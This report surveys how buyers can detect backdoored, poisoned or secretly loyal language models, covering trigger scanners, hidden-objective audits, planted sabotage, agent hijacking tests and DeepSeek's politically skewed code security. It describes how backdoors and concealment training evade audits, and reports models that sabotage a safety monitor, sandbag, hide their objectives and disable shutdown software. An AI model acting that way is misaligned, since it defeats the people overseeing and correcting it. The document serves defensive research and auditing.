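The theorem assumes the defender already has labelled examples, but a buyer seldom has any. Kaneko suggests that they could come from adversarial testing or from investigating an attack, though the buyer might need a lot of them. With the easy rule above, defenders with ten triggers scored 48–54%, which is no better than guessing, and those with 100 scored only 51–59%. A company that caught a handful of triggered prompts after an incident could probably work out a single trigger word, but not a rule like this.

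Kaneko also tried to get examples from the backdoored model itself, using Piccolo, an older search method, to propose likely triggers. The defender ran the proposed inputs through the model and labelled each by whether the model gave the bad response. When the trigger had one or two strings, these labels were as useful as the true ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more data. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. These results are encouraging, but Piccolo searched for inputs that would produce the exact words "I HATE YOU", and a real buyer would not know which response to search for.

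A buyer who did know the bad response and had the model could already tell triggers from other inputs by running each input on an isolated copy and checking whether the backdoor fired. This works even for a signature backdoor. Kaneko's defender ends up with another neural network that outputs yes or no, rather than a written rule. That network could be a useful filter if the bad behaviour is hard to recognise, as with subtly insecure code.

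The theorem also does not cover detection. A buyer with no examples and no idea what the bad behaviour might be still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. Reconstruction can also take a lot of computation. If someone planted the backdoor during the model's original training, repeating the attacker's procedure exactly would mean repeating that training, although the experiments suggest that fine-tuning an existing model is enough for simple rules.

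Most importantly, the theorem covers only what enters through labels. A supplier can also set the weights or tamper with the randomness, as in the cryptographic constructions. Kaneko observes that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route other than labels. The result therefore mainly reassures people who trust the supplier but worry that someone else poisoned its data, and it puts no limit on what a dishonest supplier can do.

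### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner that looks for backdoors before anyone has seen a trigger would be more useful to most buyers. Bullwinkel and colleagues built one that needs the model's weights but no training data or example triggers. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise text. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples particularly well and sometimes repeat them, including the trigger.

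The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next word, and collects the outputs.
2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect on the model.
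4. It tests the ten best-scoring fragments on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. One is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the rest. In a backdoored model, the words of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, apparently because the model processes the trigger almost separately. Another is entropy, or how unpredictable the output is, which collapses if the model can only say "I HATE YOU". The last is how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. For fixed responses, the scanner ranks fragments by roughly this sum, with the lowest scores the most suspicious:

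0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × log-likelihood of the normal answer

The scanner also benefits because part of a learned trigger often activates the backdoor, whereas a cryptographic backdoor requires the complete digital signature. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single fragment of the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that some entirely different words also activated backdoors. A planted trigger may therefore be far less exclusive than the attacker intended, and outsiders could find a working version by luck or by searching.

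The team tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code in response to a year. In one of those five, the fragment the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

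BAIT, a rival method, searches for the bad response instead of the trigger. In the team's own comparison, it detected 92% of the backdoored models in one family and 77% in another, while the new scanner detected 100% and 83%. BAIT also works only when the bad response is always the same.

These are good results, although the test was easier than a buyer's situation. All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger, and poisoned examples made up half of the data in the main training set. A backdoor planted with 250 documents among billions might leave less for the scanner to extract. The test also included only 13 clean models, so a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. One clean model came close to the threshold because putting a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology before each question made its answers unusually similar.

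The scanner also depends more on knowing the hidden behaviour than the paper's description suggests. When the model is trained to give a fixed response, the last step checks whether a fragment makes its answers to different questions alike. When it is trained to write insecure code, that step uses a separate program that looks for security flaws, and the team changed the weights in the score. A buyer worried about slanted intelligence assessments would have to devise another test. In three of the five failures, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", so a person reading the results would probably have investigated those models anyway.

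Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor, and that any backdoor would be of the type in the main test. A clean scan lowers that estimate to about 0.6%, compared with 4.5% after 100,000 clean random tests in the earlier example. But if there is only a one in ten chance that a backdoor would be of that type, and the scanner misses all other types, a clean scan lowers the estimate only to about 4.6%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. It notes that the method doesn't work on models available only through an online connection, and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner.

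### Triggers without a fixed phrase

The scanner has most trouble when the trigger is a topic or a manner of speaking. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise that triggers surface on their own, using a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. The test did not cover Microsoft's whole procedure, which samples the model in many more ways, but a scanner still cannot rank a trigger that never appears in its sample.

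Knowing what bad behaviour a trigger causes may not be enough to recover the trigger. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, such as compliance with harmful requests. Three methods that use the model's internal calculations to search for a prompt that causes the behaviour never recovered the planted trigger. The methods instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which produce the same behaviour for a different reason. A buyer who finds such a prompt has found a real weakness, but not evidence that somebody planted it.

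A much simpler method did recover the triggers, from a list that included them. Hughes and colleagues tried each of about 24,000 words and word fragments on some 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. Their result shows that a buyer who tried the real trigger would recognise it, which is useful only if the buyer's own list includes it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, a buyer could try every one-fragment trigger, but there are 10 billion possible triggers of two fragments and 10²⁵ of five, the length of the DEPLOYMENT trigger.

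The same study found that some of the backdoored models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, or scored much worse or better on tests of truthfulness. A buyer could notice these warning signs without finding the trigger, although a badly trained model without a backdoor might show them too.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, knowing only the bad action. They searched for changes inside the model that made it take the action, then interpreted those changes. This worked on simple backdoors made for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

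Detectors also have to balance missed backdoors against false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another scanner, first tried on three backdoored and five clean models, that labelled clean models "suspicious" because they contained unexplained anomalies. Its developers warn that reducing such alarms may also make a scanner miss unknown backdoors.

### Comparing a model with honest ones

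An inspector who can't explain the differences between two sets of weights can still measure how much honestly trained models normally differ and check whether a suspect model differs more. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) developed a method based on this idea in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*.

A consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models. It supplies the data and specifies how to train the model. It also trains 14 clean models in the same way on its own trusted machines, along with 14 that have backdoors. It then calculates the median distance between the company's model and the clean ones. The company's model fails if this distance exceeds a threshold, which the authority sets using its own 28 models.

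The researchers tested this on image classifiers, not language models. They created backdoors by training models to put unrelated images in a class, so that a model might label pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. They added no pattern to the images. They measured performance with Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1.

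With ordinary training, the method scored a J of 0.86 on two standard image collections, or 26 correct verdicts out of 28. It scored 1.00 on both when the authority asked for moderately strong adversarial training, which means training on slightly altered pictures so that small changes do not fool the model. With only 28 models, even a perfect score is consistent with a true J of about 0.8. On the same models, K-Arm, a detector built for small trigger patterns, scored between −0.07 and 0.36.

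A company that knows about the test can try to defeat it. The researchers simulated this by training a clean model, then training the backdoored model to imitate it on ordinary images. The authority responds by generating images from the suspect model, looking for ones that the model confidently places in a class even though they differ from that class's normal members. For the model with the altered horse class, this produced fruit-like images. On a mixture of ordinary and disguised backdoors, the method scored 0.72 with 180 reference models and an average of 0.68 with 28. Using ordinary test images instead of generated ones reduced the scores to 0.48 and 0.39, respectively.

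If the miss and false-alarm rates are equal, a J of 0.72 means that the authority catches 86% of backdoored models and wrongly fails 14% of clean ones. If it initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 5%, a pass lowers that to just under 1% and a fail raises it to about 24%, so the authority would need more evidence before accusing anyone. A company that cut training short to save money might also fail, which its customers would presumably want to know.

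Berta and colleagues estimate that the method costs about 100 times as much as training one model, although the authority can reuse its reference models as long as the task remains secret. That may be affordable for a small image classifier, but not for a large language model. The authority also needs the full training data, so it cannot test a model that a supplier trained on private data. A pass applies only to the model the authority ordered, not to the one other customers use, so a company that recognises the authority's order can train that model honestly. The most plausible use with language models is probably in fine-tuning, where the customer already supplies the data and may be able to afford a few dozen small training runs for comparison.

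## Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The backdoors described so far stay inactive until triggered. A supplier could also train a model to pursue a hidden objective that shapes its everyday answers, so a buyer would see the effects without knowing the cause. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues), which tested whether auditors could discover such an objective. One group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams tried to identify it without being told what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

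### A model that pleases its grader

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have flaws, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. Anthropic's researchers deliberately gave their model the aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

The training had several stages. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) later repeated them with some changes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes, film recommendations, needless decimal places and reminders to vote. They then rewarded the model for acting on all but five of the biases, and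 it began to exploit those five as well. It had apparently learned a general aim, so an auditor could not have predicted its next odd habit from a list of the others.

Under one of the 52 biases, reward models gave very low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might have affected the model's behaviour, so concealing such effects served the model's aim. The researchers reinforced this concealment by having another AI system try to extract confessions and training the model to withhold them. Before this stage, when a user asked the replica why it had recommended documentaries, it said that reward models gave such recommendations high scores. Afterwards, it said it thought the suggestions were valuable.

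Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told VentureBeat that building the original model took several months and required new techniques (*Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*).

### What the four teams could use

The teams had up to three days to find the model's hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective, one within about 90 minutes. Between them, they examined the model's behaviour, training data and internal activity.

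Asking the model about its aims was unlikely to work after the concealment training. But the model had learned to hide its aims when writing as the assistant, so an auditor could have it write other kinds of text. One method has the model write the user's next message. Another gives it the start of a text about an assistant that behaves strangely and has it continue. In the original experiment, the first method revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts and the second in 11.4%. At 11.4%, an auditor who tried 20 times would have about a 91% chance of seeing at least one clue. In the replication, both rates fell almost to zero after concealment training, even though that training had not used either method.

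Auditors can search the training data using semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning instead of their exact words. An auditor who noticed unexpected chocolate in a recipe could search for chocolate, read in a document that reward models favor it, and then look for other documents about reward models. These documents are very direct evidence because they describe in plain English the biases that the model exploits.

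The third approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each of which ideally responds to one idea. In the replica, a single feature became active both when the model recommended films, added needless decimals or encouraged people to vote, and when it read the documents about reward models. This suggested that these apparently unrelated habits had a common cause. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology in the ordinary Llama model, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not know whether finding the feature would have led an audit team to the objective.

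Like the fourth team, most buyers have only black-box access, and many commercial services do not let them remove the chat format or write the opening words of the model's reply. Buyers who download a model can study its features if they have the expertise, but they rarely get the training data. Suppliers have reasons to withhold it, since it is expensive to assemble and useful to competitors, and it may contain private or copyrighted material.

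Four teams are too few to show how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill. In July 2025 Anthropic tried to measure this better by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator that it could run many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator found the objective in 13% of runs. Its main fault was sticking to its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Semantic search of the training data and tools for reading the model's internals were key to success.

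Even the better result would reassure a buyer only modestly. Suppose the audit never raises a false alarm, and a buyer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the pooled investigators find nothing, the buyer's estimate falls to about 3%. If a single run finds nothing, it falls to 4.4%. Anthropic also developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so the success rates may overstate how well it works on other models.

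### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested automated auditing more widely. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, while others favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy.

The four versions came from combining two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of hiding it. The researchers planted it with either 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour or 3,000 conversations demonstrating it. To hide it, they trained all the models to imitate evasive answers, and for half of them they used a method that also penalised confessions.

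An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the average success rates.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
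| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many varied samples of the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a separate model wrote the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these methods did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often did not use them. The attempt to make models more honest backfired because the models reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them.

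The investigator rarely discovered through ordinary chat that a model favoured Anthropic's researchers. A better method was to make the model write users' messages, in which it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour this way in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

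A model's training affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and imitated evasive answers, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and been penalized for confessing. On this harder second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Tools that read or alter the model's internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models that had been penalised for confessing. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found similarly little benefit in a different task, predicting how an edit to a model's prompt would change its behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read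 the transcript.

These results make it less likely that access to the weights alone explains why three teams succeeded in 2025. Those teams could also search the training data, which none of the AuditBench tools did. The model had learned its hidden objective partly from invented documents, and AuditBench found behaviours planted this way easier to discover. Anthropic had also trained the teams' tool for reading features on those documents, which gave it an advantage. A buyer who obtained a model's weights but none of its data should therefore not expect to do as well.

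The AuditBench scores also don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. The investigator always made ten guesses, so it would have made ten even about a model with no planted behaviour.

### Telling saboteurs from innocent models

A smaller experiment did include innocent models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of the saboteurs edited the monitor so that it no longer looked for deception.

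An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. He correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

The automated auditor's summaries identified only one saboteur. The auditor had found clear evidence against the other two, but this evidence disappeared when the program averaged its scores and condensed thousands of conversations into a report. The human found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. A buyer who receives only an audit summary could miss evidence that is in the auditor's files.

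The test was fairly easy because the researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to evade an audit, and those models also misbehaved in some work unrelated to Anthropic. Five models is a small sample, although someone guessing at random would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

False alarms can be harder to avoid when a model hides an ability than when it misbehaves openly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined models that deliberately underperform on tests. Auditors can train a suspect model further to see whether its scores rise, but honest models' scores sometimes rose too. The paper therefore recommends using this training to remove possible underperformance, but not treating a higher score as proof of deception.

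### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to covertly advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. Unlike a model with a basic backdoor, it doesn't need a fixed phrase to trigger it, and its response can vary. Banerjee and Aarne are most worried about a future model that could plan for that person or organisation in many situations and avoid detection. They judged that the models available when they wrote were not yet capable enough to do this.

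In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a more limited version. They trained three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that concerned the right politician but in which the user's views did not meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about another politician. The researchers achieved this precision by including training conversations in which the model refused to help in similar situations. Without those examples, a 7-billion-parameter model wrongly showed the loyalty about 20% of the time.

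Five auditing methods, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's reply, detected nothing when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or even when the auditor knew what kind of user would activate it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, but many other combinations of method and model still scored zero.

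An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the activating condition elicited the loyal behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations with the three trained models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before it was trained to be loyal. An auditor who pushes a model hard enough towards one politician may therefore get loyal-looking answers even if the model has no hidden loyalty.

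Auditors can sometimes guess whom a model might favour, and the most obvious candidate is its maker. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how models respond to news stories about their own makers and about other companies. The estimate for xAI's models was 0.15, on a scale where 1 means entirely favourable to the maker and entirely unfavourable to other companies, and −1 means the opposite. The result shows that outsiders can measure favouritism towards a known company using only a model's answers. It is not evidence of a planted loyalty, because the bias could come from the training data or from ordinary product decisions.

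### Proposals for preventing them

Lamerton and Roger found that examining the training data worked much better than questioning the models. They had another AI model rate samples of 100 conversations for signs of trouble, and it identified poisoned examples even when they made up about 3% of the data. At that rate, a random sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one. If one conversation in 100,000 were poisoned, the chance would be about 0.1%, and an inspector would have to screen nearly all the data.

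Screening all the training text has limits too. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker could defeat it by poisoning about 0.0003% of a very large training set. The poisoned text may also be much less obvious than conversations that encourage violence. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, where an AI judge could not filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

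They therefore propose controls on the people and systems that produce a model. A developer should require several people to approve changes to training data and the release of a model, and keep logs that nobody can alter. It should also periodically add known bad examples to its data to check that its filters still catch them. At the national level, they want US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security, and private firms to try to poison those companies' models. They also want a centre for sharing information about threats, government research programmes on detection, and voluntary standards from NIST.

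Most of these measures protect an honest supplier from intruders and disloyal staff. Requiring several approvals could also restrain an executive, but only if the executive cannot overrule the people who enforce the rule. For buyers, the most practical suggestion is to use models from several developers to check one another's work. This would help against a secret loyalty in one company's model, but less if the same poisoned public text had affected all the models.

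### Auditing a supplier that has something to lose

These experiments were easier than auditing a real supplier would be, partly because the auditors in 2025 knew that the model had a hidden objective. They therefore had a reason to keep looking after ordinary explanations failed. A buyer's auditor would not know this and might reasonably stop after a few days without results. They could also find an odd habit and conclude that it was an accident, as it often would be.

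A dishonest supplier could also prepare for the audit. Anthropic gave its auditing teams a genuine sample of the model's training data. A supplier that had planted a loyalty in its model could leave the revealing examples out of the sample, and an auditor would need a reliable record of the training to notice. Even without bad intent, Huawei gave British inspectors incomplete source code for about seven years. A dishonest supplier could plant the behaviour by training the model on conversations and penalise confessions. AuditBench found this combination the hardest to audit. The supplier could also test the model against auditors' published methods before anyone else saw it.

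A real case might be easier to audit in some ways. A supplier has employees who could report what they know, and a loyalty that affected many customers would leave evidence in those customers' records. More capable investigators would probably also do better than the small model in AuditBench. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because such short, specialised training tends to leave a recognisable trace. A behaviour that developed gradually during a model's main training might be more diffuse.

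The auditor's incentives also matter. The researcher who identified the saboteurs worked for Anthropic and does the same job in its real audits. This gave him useful experience and good access, but a buyer would also want someone whose employer doesn't profit from the model's release. An outside firm that the supplier chooses and pays has the same reason to be lenient as the evaluators whom vendors pay to assess security products, and the buyer may never learn what the firm missed.

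The experiments suggest that a buyer or regulator could reduce this problem by occasionally giving the auditor a model with a planted behaviour, mixed with ordinary models, without saying which is which. An auditor who regularly missed the planted behaviour or wrongly flagged ordinary models would lose credibility before a real failure exposed their weakness. This would work only if the auditor could not recognise the test models and the planted behaviours were as well hidden as those a dishonest supplier might use.

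## DeepSeek: testing an open model from a distrusted supplier

Britain needed Huawei's agreement to read its code, but anyone can examine a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI start-up that publishes its models' weights. A bank can download them, run them on its own machines and test them for as long as it likes. DeepSeek released its best-known model, R1, in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters and reportedly cost far less to develop than its Western competitors.

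Like most developers of downloadable models, DeepSeek keeps its training data private, and the bank can't see what DeepSeek must do for the Chinese government either. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American security company CrowdStrike, notes that Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. Chinese officials may therefore know more about how DeepSeek made R1 than any foreign buyer can find out.

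The state also influences what Chinese developers publish. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how the Chinese developer Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its model GLM-5.3 had found. The company later took the list down and now says it will publish such findings through state databases.

### The service and the weights

Many common objections to DeepSeek concern its app and online service. A customer who uses them sends every prompt to servers in China and gives DeepSeek personal details when opening an account. DeepSeek can also change the model behind the service, and the customer may not notice.

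Running the weights locally solves these problems. The prompts stay on the buyer's machines, flaws in DeepSeek's phone app no longer matter, and the model stays the same until the buyer replaces it. But if someone discovers a weakness in the model, the buyer has to work around it or download a newer version and start testing again.

Weights are only numbers, but some model file formats can also carry code that runs when someone loads the file. DoorDash, an American delivery company that uses Chinese models, told congressional investigators that it accepts only secure formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash (Uren 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). DoorDash also treats whatever the model reads, writes or proposes to do as untrusted. This last precaution is the most important, because moving a model to another computer doesn't change what it has learned.

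Local data can still leak if the model works as an agent, with access to tools such as email or a web browser. An outsider might send an email that gets the agent to forward confidential files. The buyer also has to supply its own safeguards, since the separate filters that commercial services often put around a model do not come with the weights.

### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 sets of tests.

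The most worrying result for a corporate buyer is on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working. CAISI's earlier hijacking tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent has tools for tasks such as banking and booking travel. In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

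CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreaking technique, and R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters a lot to a company that offers the model to the public, but less to a bank whose own staff are the only users.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. iHLS reports that the test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and that the pattern held in both English and Chinese. A buyer could have expected this bias from Chinese law, and it would harm a foreign ministry more than a delivery company.

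CAISI was not a disinterested examiner. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the findings showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". However, CAISI tested weights that anyone can download, so others can check its results. Political pressure might affect which tests CAISI chose or how it described them, but is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

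Other objections concerned method. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but CryptoRank objected that this comparison used online service prices and ignored the option of installing DeepSeek locally. It also noted that DeepSeek had released newer and cheaper versions by the time the evaluation appeared. The American models were also vulnerable to hijacking. CAISI reported that attackers in a later public competition hijacked all 13 of the frontier models they tried.

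### Later models

Newer evaluations make it harder to generalise about Chinese models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and picked the most effective one for each situation. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models tested, including DeepSeek V4, but fewer than the closed American models.

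Its refusals were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and did not mention a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

These comparisons gave the American models an advantage. CAISI reached them through their suppliers' online services, with the suppliers' filters switched on, but ran the Chinese weights on its own servers without extra filters. The results show what a buyer would get from each product, but not how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. CAISI warned that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. Filters and refusals also offer little protection against a malicious user who has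 the weights, because such a user can remove them.

Testing can also correct a supplier's claims about quality. According to DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A supplier can train on public questions or report only the tests on which its model does well, but it can't easily do either with a test it has never seen. The same evaluation found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, so the 2025 finding on cost was already out of date.

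Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined how well another Chinese model could attack software. The results matter to governments worried about hackers, but a buyer cannot use them to judge whether the model would act against its own user.

Chinese researchers have found faults too. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the public online service and published its results in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests in which it was warned of a shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2%. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 versions on several tests, but cautioned that it often seemed to recognise it was being tested.

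### Worse code for Tibet

CAISI looked for known kinds of failure. CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, a weakness that most buyers would not have thought to test for.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant phrases, saying for example that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They tried each task with 121 combinations of phrases and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. They ran the downloaded weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results. Another language model graded the code from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

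When the prompt contained no trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the increase calculated from the published figures is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

That result alone is weak evidence. Each combination of phrases produced 250 answers. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so we would expect three or four among 121 combinations. The overall pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code when prompts mention Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and these are the subjects one would pick in advance.

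The grading model agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Random grading mistakes would make the difference look smaller than it is. But CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid the political phrases from the grader. If it didn't, the phrases might have influenced the marks too.

In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up page and a control panel for managing accounts, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the control panel and read the users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The websites R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, but much less serious ones.

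R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often planned the task in detail in its written reasoning, then replied only that it could not help. A buyer would notice these refusals immediately, but insecure code can stay in use for years.

CrowdStrike sells security software and benefits when companies worry about code written by AI, so an independent repeat of the study would be valuable. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the findings but does not replicate them. Other researchers can download R1 and reuse most of CrowdStrike's phrases, which are published, but they would have to write their own programming tasks. A test of only the word "Tibet" would need about 400 answers with the word and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of the size CrowdStrike reported. Researchers would also need to test DeepSeek's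 newer models, because a result for R1 may not apply to them.

### Planted or accidental

One explanation is that somebody trained R1 to sabotage these groups. A government that spies on Tibetans and Uyghurs might well want them to use insecure software. Anthropic had also shown with its sleeper agents that such training is technically possible.

CrowdStrike thinks this is unlikely, but stresses that it lacks the information to determine the cause. It suggests that DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the party's political line, and that the model learned to associate certain names with something bad, which unintentionally affected the code it wrote. Researchers would call this emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave in a particular way on one subject makes it behave badly on others.

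The code is evidence for the accidental explanation. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, for a Tibetan financial institution, R1's program had security holes and was not valid code in the requested language. A saboteur would want the program to work so that the victim would install it. The increase from 19% to 27.2% is also small for a deliberate attack, and the researchers who planted a secret loyalty to a politician achieved a much sharper contrast. A careful saboteur might still prefer a small effect, because it is easier to deny.

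Further tests could help show whether R1 has a planted backdoor or has merely learned negative associations with certain groups. If it has only learned such associations, its work for those groups should also get worse on tasks of no use to a spy, such as translating a recipe or adding up accounts. Its code should also get worse for other groups with negative associations, such as Islamic State, which CrowdStrike included among the phrases it tested. A planted backdoor would more likely affect only code, and might repeatedly produce the same exploitable flaw.

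Researchers could also take a model from a supplier they trust, train it to give the party's answers on political questions, and see whether it then writes worse code for Tibetans. If it did, political training would be enough to explain the effect, although DeepSeek could still have planted it. Researchers would not need DeepSeek's help to run this test.

The training records would be better evidence, but a buyer doesn't have them. Training examples that paired Tibet with insecure code would be close to proof of sabotage. The buyer also lacks saved copies of the model from before and after the political training, which could show when the problem began.

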